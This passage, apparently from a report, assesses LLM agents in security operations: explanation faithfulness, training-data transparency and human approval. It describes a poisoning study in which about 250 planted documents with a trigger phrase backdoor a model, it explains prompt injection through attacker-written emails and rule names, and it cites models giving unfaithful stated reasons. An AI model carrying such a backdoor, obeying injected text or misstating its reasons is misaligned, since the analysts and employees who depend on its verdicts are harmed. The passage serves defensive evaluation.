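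But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. For GPT-5.2 the figure was 7.7%. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

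Both sets of results can be right. A model's stated reasons are often informative, but they can leave out something that changed the answer. Readers can't tell from the text when this has happened, so stated reasons are a weak basis for locking an account unless someone checks the evidence.

None of these experiments used security alerts. Studies of explanations in security have instead usually tested whether the explanations are correct. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), an LLM scored explanations of correctly detected attacks by comparing them with descriptions of what had happened. Average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5, depending on the task. A high score means the explanation fits the attack, but the model could have flagged the activity for another reason.

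Factual errors in an explanation are easier to catch than a wrong account of why the model made its decision. *eX-NIDS* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3, both now old models, sometimes explained network alerts with values that differed from the data or didn't appear in it. Software can check for such errors by searching the log for each quoted value. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, all the quoted evidence passed that check, but more than half of the "normal" decisions stayed the same without it, so accurate quotations don't necessarily show why a model made its decision.

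### Looking inside the model

An LLM converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce the answer. In one method, activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another to see whether the answer changes.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used this method to test whether models rely on the steps they write down. They told two small models to follow chains of two to six made-up facts and write out each step. For each step, they ran a second version with one fact changed. They then copied the activations for the changed step into the original run and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the new fact implied.

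Copying activations to the intended position produced the expected change for 76.9% of the steps in Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Copying them to a random position produced that change only 11.3% of the time, so most of the written steps affected the answer. Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps, and its rate fell from 68% for two-step problems to 30% for six-step ones.

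Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried simply editing the written step and letting the model continue. This changed the answer as expected in 88.2% of cases, so they conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. Part of the gap could come from the patching method itself, since even patching the underlying fact instead of the written step changed the answer as expected only 83% of the time.

This method would be hard to use on the login case. The researchers knew which answer each changed fact should produce, but nobody has a list of correct answers for an alert with hundreds of log entries. They also needed access to the model's activations, which a SOC doesn't have if it uses a commercial model over the internet. Success on a small model with made-up facts doesn't guarantee that the method works on a much larger one. Even if the method worked, it would show that the model used the device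 record, but not which training examples led it to treat unknown devices as suspicious.

Reading a model's written reasoning is an easier way to monitor it, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Justifying an action without explaining the model

A SOC can justify locking an account without knowing why the model recommended it. Suppose the mailbox log shows that someone logged in from Singapore created a rule forwarding mail to an outside address. An analyst phones the employee in Cologne who owns the account, and she says she didn't create the rule and has never seen the address. The log and her answer show that someone else was using her account. That evidence justifies the lock, even if the model recommended it only because it had learned to distrust logins from Singapore.

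A bad decision can also have a faithful explanation. The LLM that misclassified nightly backups as data theft may really have flagged them because they were large, encrypted and sent at night. Those reasons would explain the alert, but they wouldn't justify isolating the backup server.

Someone defending a single account lock mainly needs evidence about that account, but a CISO approving a policy for thousands of future locks also needs to know how the model behaves. If the model relies on the word "Singapore", the policy will lock out every employee who travels there, even if the first lock was well justified. Practitioners in the interviews had seen a similar problem with phishing, where a model flagged messages as malicious because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. An engineer could test for this by correcting the English and leaving the links and sender unchanged.

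Some systems require evidence for the verdict rather than rely on a persuasive explanation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), one LLM investigates an alert, another challenges its conclusion, and a third decides. The third has instructions to base its confidence on the quality of the evidence, however persuasive the arguments. To close an alert as a false positive, it should find evidence that the activity was harmless, or establish that the alert itself contains nothing suspicious. Finding no other signs of an attack isn't enough. These rules are sensible, but an LLM may not follow its instructions.

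Another approach takes the final decision away from the model. *MARS* (2026) describes a system for analysing malware in which an LLM makes claims about a file and assigns each a category and severity. Fixed rules then calculate the score. Anyone with the stored claims can repeat the calculation and get the same result.

In the login case, the LLM could record that the device is unregistered and that the mailbox forwards to an outside address, and a fixed rule could decide whether those findings justify a lock. That decision would then be as easy to explain as a playbook. The findings could still be wrong and, as *MARS* points out, can vary from one run to the next. But an analyst can check a finding about a forwarding rule against the mailbox log without knowing how the model produced it.

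### Spam filters and antivirus software

Spam filters and antivirus software have acted automatically for decades, and many use statistical models whose individual decisions are hard to explain. If companies accept an unexplained decision to quarantine a file, it seems inconsistent to reject an LLM's unexplained decision to lock an account.

The objection is right that an automatic action doesn't always need an explanation. But these older products usually differ from an LLM agent in how much they can do, how well their error rates are known and how easily users can undo a wrong action.

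A spam filter mostly decides whether to deliver, hold or reject a message. An agent with permission to manage accounts and servers can take many more actions, and can combine them in ways nobody has tested. The difference comes from the permissions rather than the type of model. An LLM that can only move messages to a junk folder can take no more actions than a spam filter. One SOC in the interviews built an LLM application to examine more than 300 emails that got past its spam filters. The analyst was "pleasantly surprised" by the results but gave no error rate.

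Error rates are easier to measure for spam filters because the filters make so many decisions. If 10,000 employees each receive 50 messages a day, the filter makes 500,000 decisions daily, and employees can report messages it wrongly sent to the junk folder. A SOC that locks five accounts a day would need about 274 years to make as many decisions as the filter makes in one day.

Test results for antivirus software also carry over more easily from one company to another. A test laboratory can run a product on large collections of malicious and harmless files, and a malicious file is usually malicious wherever it appears. But a large encrypted transfer at night may be theft at one company and a backup at another, so the second company can't rely on an error rate measured at the first.

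Results can vary even between data sets of the same kind. In Kong and colleagues' study, the LLM was more accurate than LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning method, on one data set (98.4% versus 97.6%) but less accurate on the other (98.2% versus 99.9%). A buyer could not have learned from better explanations which system would make fewer mistakes on her own network.

A spam filter's mistakes are usually easy to reverse, since the recipient can move the message back to the inbox. Antivirus software can often restore a quarantined file. An account lock takes more effort to undo, and isolating a production server can cause losses that reconnecting it won't recover. But the older products aren't always safer. For example, a faulty Defender rule deleted users' shortcuts.

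Gartner's claim that a lack of transparency makes leaders hesitate is therefore too broad if it applies equally to every action. Opacity matters less for a narrow action that is easy to reverse and has a known error rate. A company could reasonably let a model it can't explain make users log in again, provided it had measured how often the model was wrong. Opacity matters much more if the same model can isolate servers, because cases that call for isolation are too rare to give a reliable error rate. The CISO then has to rely more on the model's reasons, even though she can't be sure they are faithful. D'Hoinne and Litan's qualification that the effect would be strongest "in critical operations" fits these cases better than their general claim.

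They also expected good explainability to become a selling point for vendors, or even a legal requirement in some places. A buyer should ask what a vendor means by explainability. In Darktrace's survey, 74% of leaders are waiting for it to improve. Vendors can already provide much of what these leaders want if they mean complete evidence logs and repeatable input tests. If they want an account of the computation inside a commercial model, they will have to wait for research that has so far succeeded mainly on much simpler problems.

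## What can a buyer know about the data behind the output?

A buyer can learn almost everything about the data an LLM receives while it handles a case, but very little about the data that trained it. In the login case, she can read the sign-in records and device list that the agent retrieved, but she can't find out which training documents led the model to treat an unregistered device as a sign of theft.

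The "data sources" that D'Hoinne and Litan considered opaque can form up to four layers behind a recommendation to lock an account.

| Layer | Who controls it | What a buyer can learn | What can go wrong | What she can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General training data, such as web pages, books and code | The model's developer | Broad categories, and sometimes the date when the data ends | Outdated facts, planted documents | Ask about a recent threat with search switched off |
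| Security training data, such as threat reports, telemetry (activity records from customers' systems) and analysts' past verdicts | The security vendor | Whatever the vendor chooses to publish | Wrong labels, too few rare attacks | Run old cases whose true outcome she knows |
| Run-time context, such as logs, asset lists and business information | Mostly the buyer | Nearly everything, if the product keeps an evidence log | Missing, outdated or conflicting records, and text written by attackers | Add, remove or change a record and run the case again |
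| Customer feedback, such as corrections and closed alerts | The buyer, until she shares it with the vendor | Contract terms and product settings | Leaks, careless corrections | Very little |

Some products use fewer layers. A vendor that sends each case to another company's model without training it further adds no security training data of its own.

### Two partly documented examples

In April 2025 Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model that anyone can download. Cisco started from Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text from up to December 2023. Cisco then trained the model further on about five billion tokens of security text from the public web, collected up to April 2025. Cisco has described how it gathered and filtered this text but hasn't published it. A buyer therefore knows the size, age and general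 origin of both datasets, but can't check whether either one contains a particular threat report or whether that report was accurate.

Microsoft has published a sample of a different kind of training data, the verdicts that customers' analysts gave on earlier security incidents. In 2024 its researchers described the system behind guided response, a feature of Security Copilot that learns from these verdicts to classify incidents and recommend actions. They also released GUIDE, a data set with 13 million pieces of evidence from one million incidents, together with the customers' verdicts. Guided response uses conventional machine learning to classify incidents, so GUIDE does not show what data trained the LLM in Security Copilot.

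### How training data leads to wrong verdicts

Threat knowledge goes out of date. Cisco's original model contains no information about flaws published after April 2025, so a SOC running it today would have to supply that information at run time. CrowdStrike found that attackers mostly exploit flaws within 48 hours after working attack code is released, and no vendor retrains a large model that quickly. An older model given fresh threat reports can therefore draw on more current information than a newer model without them.

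Almost all the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed linked a model's decline over time to changing threats, but one CISO said the attacks of the past five to ten years were "still largely the same". Both views can be right, because criminals still steal passwords but keep changing the addresses and software they use.

Wrong labels are harder to notice. Suppose a vendor trains a model on 1,000 past impossible-travel alerts. Twenty were real account thefts, but hurried analysts closed ten of those as harmless. A model that reproduces every verdict would score 100% when the vendor checks it against the analysts' verdicts, but it would miss half the thefts. A buyer can avoid relying on wrong verdicts by testing the product on cases she has confirmed independently, for example by phoning the account's owner.

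A model trained mostly on common attacks can also miss rare ones. If 990 of 1,000 attacks in the training data are password thefts and ten involve tampered software updates, a model can miss every tampered update and still catch 99% of the attacks. One engineer in the interviews feared that a model would favour frequent threats and overlook rarer, more sophisticated ones. A buyer should therefore ask for results by type of attack and the number of cases behind each.

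D'Hoinne and Litan expected generative AI to perform worse than the most experienced teams at specialised work, such as responding to advanced attacks, because its outputs come partly from crowdsourced data that reflects "lower maturity practices". A model trained on data from thousands of SOCs might close alerts as hastily as the average SOC does. That could still be an improvement for a company with two overworked analysts, but a step backwards for a bank with a strong team.

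The argument is plausible, but their note includes no measurements to support it. They also assume that a model imitates the average example in its training data, but developers can give more weight to better examples or train a model on tasks where software can check the answer. A bank would learn more by comparing the product's verdicts with those of its own best analysts on the same past cases than by finding out where the training data came from.

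Bias was among the least discussed of the five risks that Thurner and colleagues presented to practitioners. One CISO said a technical system isn't biased unless someone builds the bias in. The engineer who worried about rare attacks felt unable to act, because the training data was up to "the company providing the model".

This fits poorly with Gartner's view that opaque data sources make leaders hesitate. If training data were a major reason for keeping the approval step, more participants would probably have brought up its flaws. But the researchers' definition of bias mentioned "unfair decisions", which may have made participants think of discrimination rather than missed attacks. Some may also have stopped worrying about the training data because they can't change it.

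### Planted documents

Attackers can deliberately add false or harmful material to training data, a practice called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would become impractical as training sets grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

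The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, meaning that the model would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

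The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. To make up 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This result may matter more to security vendors, who often fine-tune models and may use examples from customers whose networks attackers have already entered.

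The study doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a security product, or that 250 documents could make one ignore an attack. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers left open whether more complex ones need more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean data.

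The study undermines the reassurance that a training set is too large to poison. A buyer can't rule out a backdoor with ordinary tests either, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Megas and colleagues also warn in their NIST draft that some vulnerabilities are inherent in a model's training data and can be difficult to mitigate.

Attackers can influence the output more simply through the run-time context, because they write some of it. The sender of a phishing email writes its subject and body, and an attacker who creates a forwarding rule chooses its name. An LLM reads this text together with its instructions and may follow a command hidden in it, an attack known as prompt injection. A playbook that only checks whether a forwarding rule exists isn't vulnerable to this attack.

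Thurner and colleagues had left poisoning and prompt injection off their list of risks, but participants kept raising them. One engineer considered the danger high for LLMs open to the public and lower for private ones. But restricting access to staff gives limited protection in a SOC, where the agent still reads emails and logs from outside. A buyer can put a harmless instruction in a test email and see whether it changes the agent's verdict, though passing one such test doesn't mean the agent will resist other injections.

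### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of disclosure. It scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern training data, including its sources, size and languages. The average total score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was one of the most opaque topics.

The decline partly reflects a stricter test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Nvidia and Microsoft, which sells Security Copilot, declined to take part.

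Buyers can download some models without being able to see the data behind them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26, although both publish their models' parameters. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses did much better, averaging about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the resources used to build their models, such as data and computing power. This suggests that paying customers can get answers when they ask. The scores cover the developers' main models as of May 2025, so they are of little use for judging the newer models in current products.

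Even a high score might not help a security buyer much. For several indicators, a developer has to disclose only its five largest sources of a given kind, and security text is a tiny part of the whole. Cisco's five billion tokens, for example, are about one three-thousandth of the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. A model might therefore do well on a public security test because the answers were in its training data, which is another reason for a buyer to test it on her own unpublished cases.

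Since August 2025, the EU has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on its market to publish a summary of the model's training content. The official template covers the main data sets, the most heavily used websites, and whether the company trained on its users' data. For models already on the market by then, including Llama 3.1, the deadline is August 2027.

The summary is meant largely for copyright holders and others with legal interests in the data, so the model's provider doesn't have to state in it whether a threat report was accurate or who labelled an alert. It also rarely covers a security vendor's own training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, far more than Cisco would have needed to train on its five billion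 tokens.

The EU's AI Act entitles vendors that build products on another company's AI model to more information about the training data than the public gets. The model's developer must tell them the type and origin of the data and how it selected the data, though some open-source models are exempt. The buyer has no such right, but she can ask her vendor what it received.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. But it exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity, which could well include a product that only investigates alerts.

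An inventory of AI components, often called an AI bill of materials, lists the models, data sets and software in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software inventories, added fields for AI models and data sets in 2023 and 2024 respectively. If researchers discover that someone has poisoned a public data set, a CISO with a complete inventory can quickly find which of her products used it. But the inventory is only as complete as the vendor makes it, and it doesn't show how much each data set contributed.

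### Tracing an output to its training data

Even a complete list of sources wouldn't show which of them led to a particular recommendation. Training changes a model's parameters slightly with each batch of examples, and the effects of millions of documents mix together. The model contains no record of which document changed what.

To find out whether one document mattered, a developer could train the model again without it and see whether the recommendation changed. Nobody would do that with a large commercial model over a single account lock. A method called influence functions estimates the result instead. Let f be the score the model gives to "disable the account", and N the number of training examples. Removing example z changes f by approximately

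Δf ≈ (1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is how the error on example z changes with the model's parameters, and ∇f is how the score changes with them. H⁻¹ adjusts for how the parameters affect the error over the whole training set. An example has a large influence if learning from it changes the parameters that determine the score.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied a version of this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The outputs they examined generally reflected the influence of many passages rather than a handful of memorised ones. The method can help a developer find suspicious examples after a failure. But it requires access to the model's parameters and training data, and for large models its estimates can differ from the results of retraining.

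Removing one document at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group. If an attacker plants 500 documents and 250 are enough to create the backdoor, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each would appear harmless. The same thing happened with the device and the forwarding rule when the engineer removed one input at a time.

Another approach is to search the training data for passages that match the output word for word. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this within seconds for the institute's own models, whose training data is public. If a model recommends disabling an account because of "suspicious sign-in activity", the tool might find that phrase in thousands of incident reports, but this wouldn't prove that any of those reports caused the recommendation.

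A threat report is much easier to trace if the software retrieved it for the case, because the evidence log shows which report the model received and when. The log does not show whether the model used the report.

### The nightly backups

About half the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed traced unreliable output to poor context in their own SOCs rather than to the model. One engineer blamed "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another said that many customers had bought security products that didn't work well together, and that some hadn't installed them.

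The clearest example is the LLM that kept flagging nightly backups. The SOC manager thought this happened because the model lacked information about the company's normal processes. Adding general training data wouldn't have helped, because one company's backup schedule isn't on the public web. Training a model on a schedule that might change next month wouldn't make sense either.

The SOC can test this explanation by giving the model the schedule and running the case again. It should also try variations, because a model that always relies on the schedule would be dangerous.

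| Case | What the model should do | What a failure suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual backup, no schedule | Say that it can't rule out a routine transfer | It is too confident when information is missing |
| Usual backup, current schedule | Treat the transfer as harmless | It doesn't use the context properly |
| Transfer at the usual time, but to an unknown address | Flag it | It accepts anything sent during the backup period |
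| Backup that differs from an outdated schedule | Report the conflict and ask for a check | It doesn't handle conflicting records |

If the model gets the second case right, missing context probably caused the false alarms. If it still flags the backup, the problem is in the model or in how the product presents the information. The third case matters because a thief who learns the schedule could copy data during the same hour, so the schedule needs to include each backup's destination and normal size as well as its time.

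Thurner and colleagues warn that the participants were experts in SOCs, not LLMs, and might have misjudged the causes of some failures. The backup example is also one person's account, with no controlled test. But it supports part of the practitioners' diagnosis, because even a very capable model can't take account of a private schedule that nobody has given it. A better model could at least detect the missing information and prompt the user for it.

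The Exaforce contributor writing in Help Net Security says the clearest difference between teams that let AI act and those that don't is the strength of the data behind it. His company's product is built around such data, so he has a commercial interest in this view. He concedes, though, that sophisticated data architecture doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. He suggests asking what the system does when evidence conflicts, and whether it pauses an action or proceeds when data is missing. A buyer can test how it handles missing data during a trial by disconnecting the device list and seeing whether the product still tries to lock accounts.

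Practitioners had used few of the remedies they suggested. Almost all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with each case, but only one reported using it. None had fine-tuned a model for their SOC. One red teamer said SOCs didn't have the training data, a SOC manager said they lacked the expertise, and an analyst considered the effort "disproportionate".

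For a problem like the backups, they may not need to fine-tune anything. A current list of backup jobs, servers and approved travel would help the LLM more than thousands of old alerts, and the SOC could correct a mistake in it the same day. Somebody still has to maintain that list, and a SOC that can't keep its asset records up to date for its analysts will have the same trouble doing it for an LLM.

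### Customers' own data

The records that make an LLM more useful are often confidential. SOC logs can include patient records, financial transactions and details of a company's weaknesses. All but one of the 25 practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed distrusted LLM providers with such data, and they reacted much more strongly to this issue than to bias. Almost all thought running the model on their own premises would easily reduce the risk of leaks. Yet 19 reported using commercial cloud services for LLMs in their SOCs.

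Keeping the model on the premises prevents a provider from misusing the data, but it doesn't prevent misuse or mistakes inside the company. One red teamer found a badly configured Copilot assistant that revealed every employee's salary. A CISO saw employees forward company data to their private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

A provider that receives data might store it, let staff read it, or train a model on it. LLMs sometimes repeat passages from their training data, so if a vendor trained a shared model on one customer's incident notes, another customer might see part of them. Engineers in the interviews worried about leaks between customers, and one managed provider gave each customer a separate server for this reason.

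D'Hoinne and Litan wrote in 2023 that companies had no way to verify that their prompts stayed private and had to rely on licence agreements. They advised security leaders to require vendors to be transparent about how they use data. More than one agreement may apply. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, for example, barred it from training models on customers' content, but that promise doesn't cover what a security vendor does with its own copy of the data.

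Whether a vendor can train models on a buyer's data may also depend on product settings. Microsoft's documentation for Security Copilot said in 2025 that the company didn't use customer data to train the underlying general-purpose models. Administrators could separately choose whether Microsoft could use their data to build and validate its security models. A buyer who read only the first statement might wrongly conclude that Microsoft couldn't train any models on customer data.

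A buyer can do little to check whether a vendor keeps its promise not to reuse her data. She could put an invented project name in her feedback and later see whether the model can produce it without access to the case. If it can, the vendor has probably reused the data. She learns almost nothing if it can't, because models don't repeat most of what they learn.

Refusing to share feedback may make a vendor's future models less useful to the buyer. D'Hoinne and Litan recommended that companies decide their position on sharing it and keep their own documentation, rather than give their insights only to the tools. If an analyst corrects a false alarm about a backup, the SOC can record the backup's server, destination and schedule in its own files. The product can then retrieve that information the next night, even if the vendor never trains on it.

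## Does approval by a person solve the problem?

A company that can't verify a model's reasons or inspect its training data can still require a person to approve each action. Approval prevents mistakes when that person has enough time, evidence beyond the model's summary, and the authority to refuse. A reviewer who receives hundreds of recommendations a day is likely to run short of time before anything else.

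### What the approver sees and can check

In the login case, an analyst receives a request to disable the finance employee's account. The request shows the proposed action, the model's summary of the evidence, and buttons to accept or refuse. She may also be able to escalate the case or send feedback, as analysts could in a simulated SOC where Mohsin and colleagues tried out an AI assistant. That system also logged the analysts' decisions.

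According to the summary, the device is unregistered and a new rule forwards mail to an outside address. To check this, the analyst has to look up the device and the rule herself or phone the employee. If she reads only the summary, she can judge whether it makes sense but not whether it is true or complete. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that an LLM wrote by itself often left out critical details or got facts wrong.

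Reviewing the same material again may not catch a mistake. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* reports that LLMs tended to miss attacks when they hadn't retrieved all the evidence, and that reviewing a conclusion in the same context could introduce new errors. Reviewing it in a separate context, with stricter rules for closing an alert, cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1% with the same model. The researchers changed several things at once, and the reviewers were LLMs. But an analyst who reads only the model's summary also can't notice a record the model never retrieved, such as an approved travel request.

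The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. It can drop the request, pass it to a second analyst, or carry out the action when a time limit expires. If it drops the request, an attacker who logs in at midnight keeps access to the mailbox until morning. If it acts when the limit expires, every account lock is automatic when nobody is working overnight, even if the written policy requires approval.

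### Thirty hours of checking a day

If an LLM recommends 600 actions a day and an analyst needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 30 hours a day, or 210 hours a week. Respondents to Torq's survey reported spending 8.6 hours a week on AI oversight. At that rate, the work would occupy about 24 analysts.

A company with one analyst on duty around the clock has at most 24 hours of review time a day. If the analyst receives 25 requests an hour and can check only 20, there are 40 requests waiting after an eight-hour shift, and a new one takes two hours to reach the front. In the earlier account example, locking automatically became the better choice once approval took more than 25 minutes. Here, the wait exceeds 25 minutes less than two hours into the shift.

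A manager could limit each check to 30 seconds, which would reduce the total to five hours. But 30 seconds is hardly enough time to open two logs, let alone phone an employee, so the analyst could only read the summary, even though the records would still list a person's approval for every action.

She could also divide her time unevenly. If she spends 20 seconds on 570 of the requests and ten minutes on the other 30, the day's work takes just over eight hours. But choosing the 30 is difficult. If she picks those with low confidence scores from the model, she will skip the ones where the score is high but the output is wrong.

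### Why people stop checking

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output without checking it as carefully as the decision requires. In a summary of research on automation, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that over-reliance can cause. In errors of commission, people follow incorrect advice, such as a recommendation to lock an innocent employee's account. In errors of omission, they miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

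Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners to rate five risks of LLMs, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all interviews. Participants feared that an analyst who trusted a wrong answer would miss a breach. One CISO said, "You don't get a second chance to patch the mistake." Most participants blamed human factors rather than the technology, and the researchers sorted these factors into seven groups.

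| Human factor | How it could affect the approver in the login case |
| --- | --- |
| Lack of expertise | A junior analyst doesn't know how a VPN can disguise a login's location, so she trusts the model's conclusion. |
| Familiarization | After months of reading summaries, she is out of practice at reading sign-in records. |
| Normalization | The last hundred recommendations seemed right, so she looks less closely at the next hundred. |
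| Time pressure | Forty other requests are waiting. |
| Burnout and fatigue | At the end of a night shift, she is too tired to question the summary. |
| Presentation bias | The summary is so logical that she doesn't notice it is wrong. |
| Identification | She regards the lock as partly the model's decision and feels less accountable for it. |

A SOC manager described how several of these could combine. People get used to an LLM in daily life, start using it at work, and find that it works. One day they skip the review because that is easier, and then skip it "again and again". Eventually the LLM makes more and more of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". The researchers classed this as a concern that participants anticipated rather than experienced, but a few practitioners admitted that they didn't always verify an LLM's output.

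Hiring more people to approve actions may not solve this. Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot an LLM's errors, but a company that needs 30 hours of checking a day will probably give much of it to junior staff. One analyst expected people to lose skills as they came to depend on LLMs, and asked how many could still read a conventional map. If he is right, human approval will become less effective over time.

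The interviews can't show how common over-reliance is, because the researchers had put it on the list themselves and participants may have overstated how carefully they check. But the concern fits evidence from other fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people over-rely on automated systems in aviation and on AI in medical diagnosis, and how much they do so appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

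### Alerts that never reach an approver

"We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one CISO told Thurner and colleagues. As SOC staff hand more decisions to LLMs, their concern is shifting from mainly false positives to real attacks that the model dismisses and nobody checks.

An approver never sees the cases that an AI closes on its own. For example, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) describes a product that closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts review only the ones it judges malicious.

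The errors can be serious. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested an LLM that closed alerts before analysts saw them. The LLM cut false positives by about 90%, from 32.7 a day to around three. But it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which part of an attack was visible to it. The detection system had caught 39 of 73 attacks, and the LLM removed between 12 and 17 of those from the analysts' queue entirely.

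A company that used that model and required approval for every account lock could truthfully say that a person approves all its responses, but it would still miss up to 17 attacks that its older software had found. Checking a sample of closed alerts would give a better idea of how often it misses attacks than adding a second approver for locks.

### What analysts ask an LLM for

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts could ask anything they liked, and they most often asked about commands (31% of queries), typically pasting one in and asking what it did. Another 22% of queries asked for help writing or editing text, and 11% concerned code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

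CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from the Australian science agency that analysed the data, interprets this as a preference for evidence over direct answers. That may be right, but analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict, because it couldn't see eSentire's systems and company policy barred them from giving it confidential data. They might ask for verdicts far more often from an agent that can read the sign-in records.

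The analysts were also volunteers. One sent roughly 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 used the model little. Singh and colleagues found the same ranking of the most common tasks when they left out the heaviest users, but they didn't measure whether the model's answers were correct or led to better decisions.

Unlike most of these queries, an approval request gives the analyst a verdict she didn't ask for. Singh and colleagues recommend showing the evidence first and leaving out labels that tell analysts what to conclude. In the login case, the analyst could review the device record and the forwarding rule and give her own verdict before seeing the model's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. But Singh and colleagues point out that such techniques can also make people rely on AI too little. The analyst would also have to work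 through the evidence in all 600 cases.

### Do explanations help people decide?

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation. The styles were a bar showing the AI's confidence, a written reason of two or three sentences, a description of what would have changed the recommendation, and a confidence bar with a written reason that participants could choose to open.

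| Explanation | Correct verdicts | Time per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Changed verdict after reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Confidence bar with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

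Participants made the most accurate decisions with the combined style, but their workload was higher than with the bar alone. They were fastest with written reasons, which novices sometimes accepted uncritically. This is worrying for approval steps because LLMs naturally produce short written reasons.

The study has serious weaknesses. Every participant received an explanation, so the study can't show that explanations are better than none. Participants reported their trust in the AI on a questionnaire, and a high score doesn't mean the AI deserved that trust. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, warns against generalising from 24 people.

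The statistics also look too strong. With 24 people and four alerts per style, the gap between the best and worst styles is about 16 correct verdicts out of 96. Rajhans reports an F value, which compares the differences between styles with random variation, of 18.42. If each verdict was scored as either right or wrong, a rough calculation gives an F of about 3, which is barely significant. The order of the four styles may be right, but the study is weak evidence for it.

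Other research is less encouraging. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an experiment outside security in which people were right 63% of the time and the AI 75%. Explaining individual predictions didn't significantly improve the accuracy of people who used the AI, and if anything lowered it. An earlier study by Lai and Tan found that explanations helped, but the AI there was far more accurate than the people, so trusting it more was bound to improve the results. An explanation that simply makes analysts trust an LLM more would therefore help a SOC only where the LLM is more accurate than they are.

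In a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, cited in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), SOC analysts made little use of a deployed tool that explained its outputs, and it didn't improve their accuracy. Evidence from security work is still thin. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how signals such as confidence scores affect analysts' decisions.

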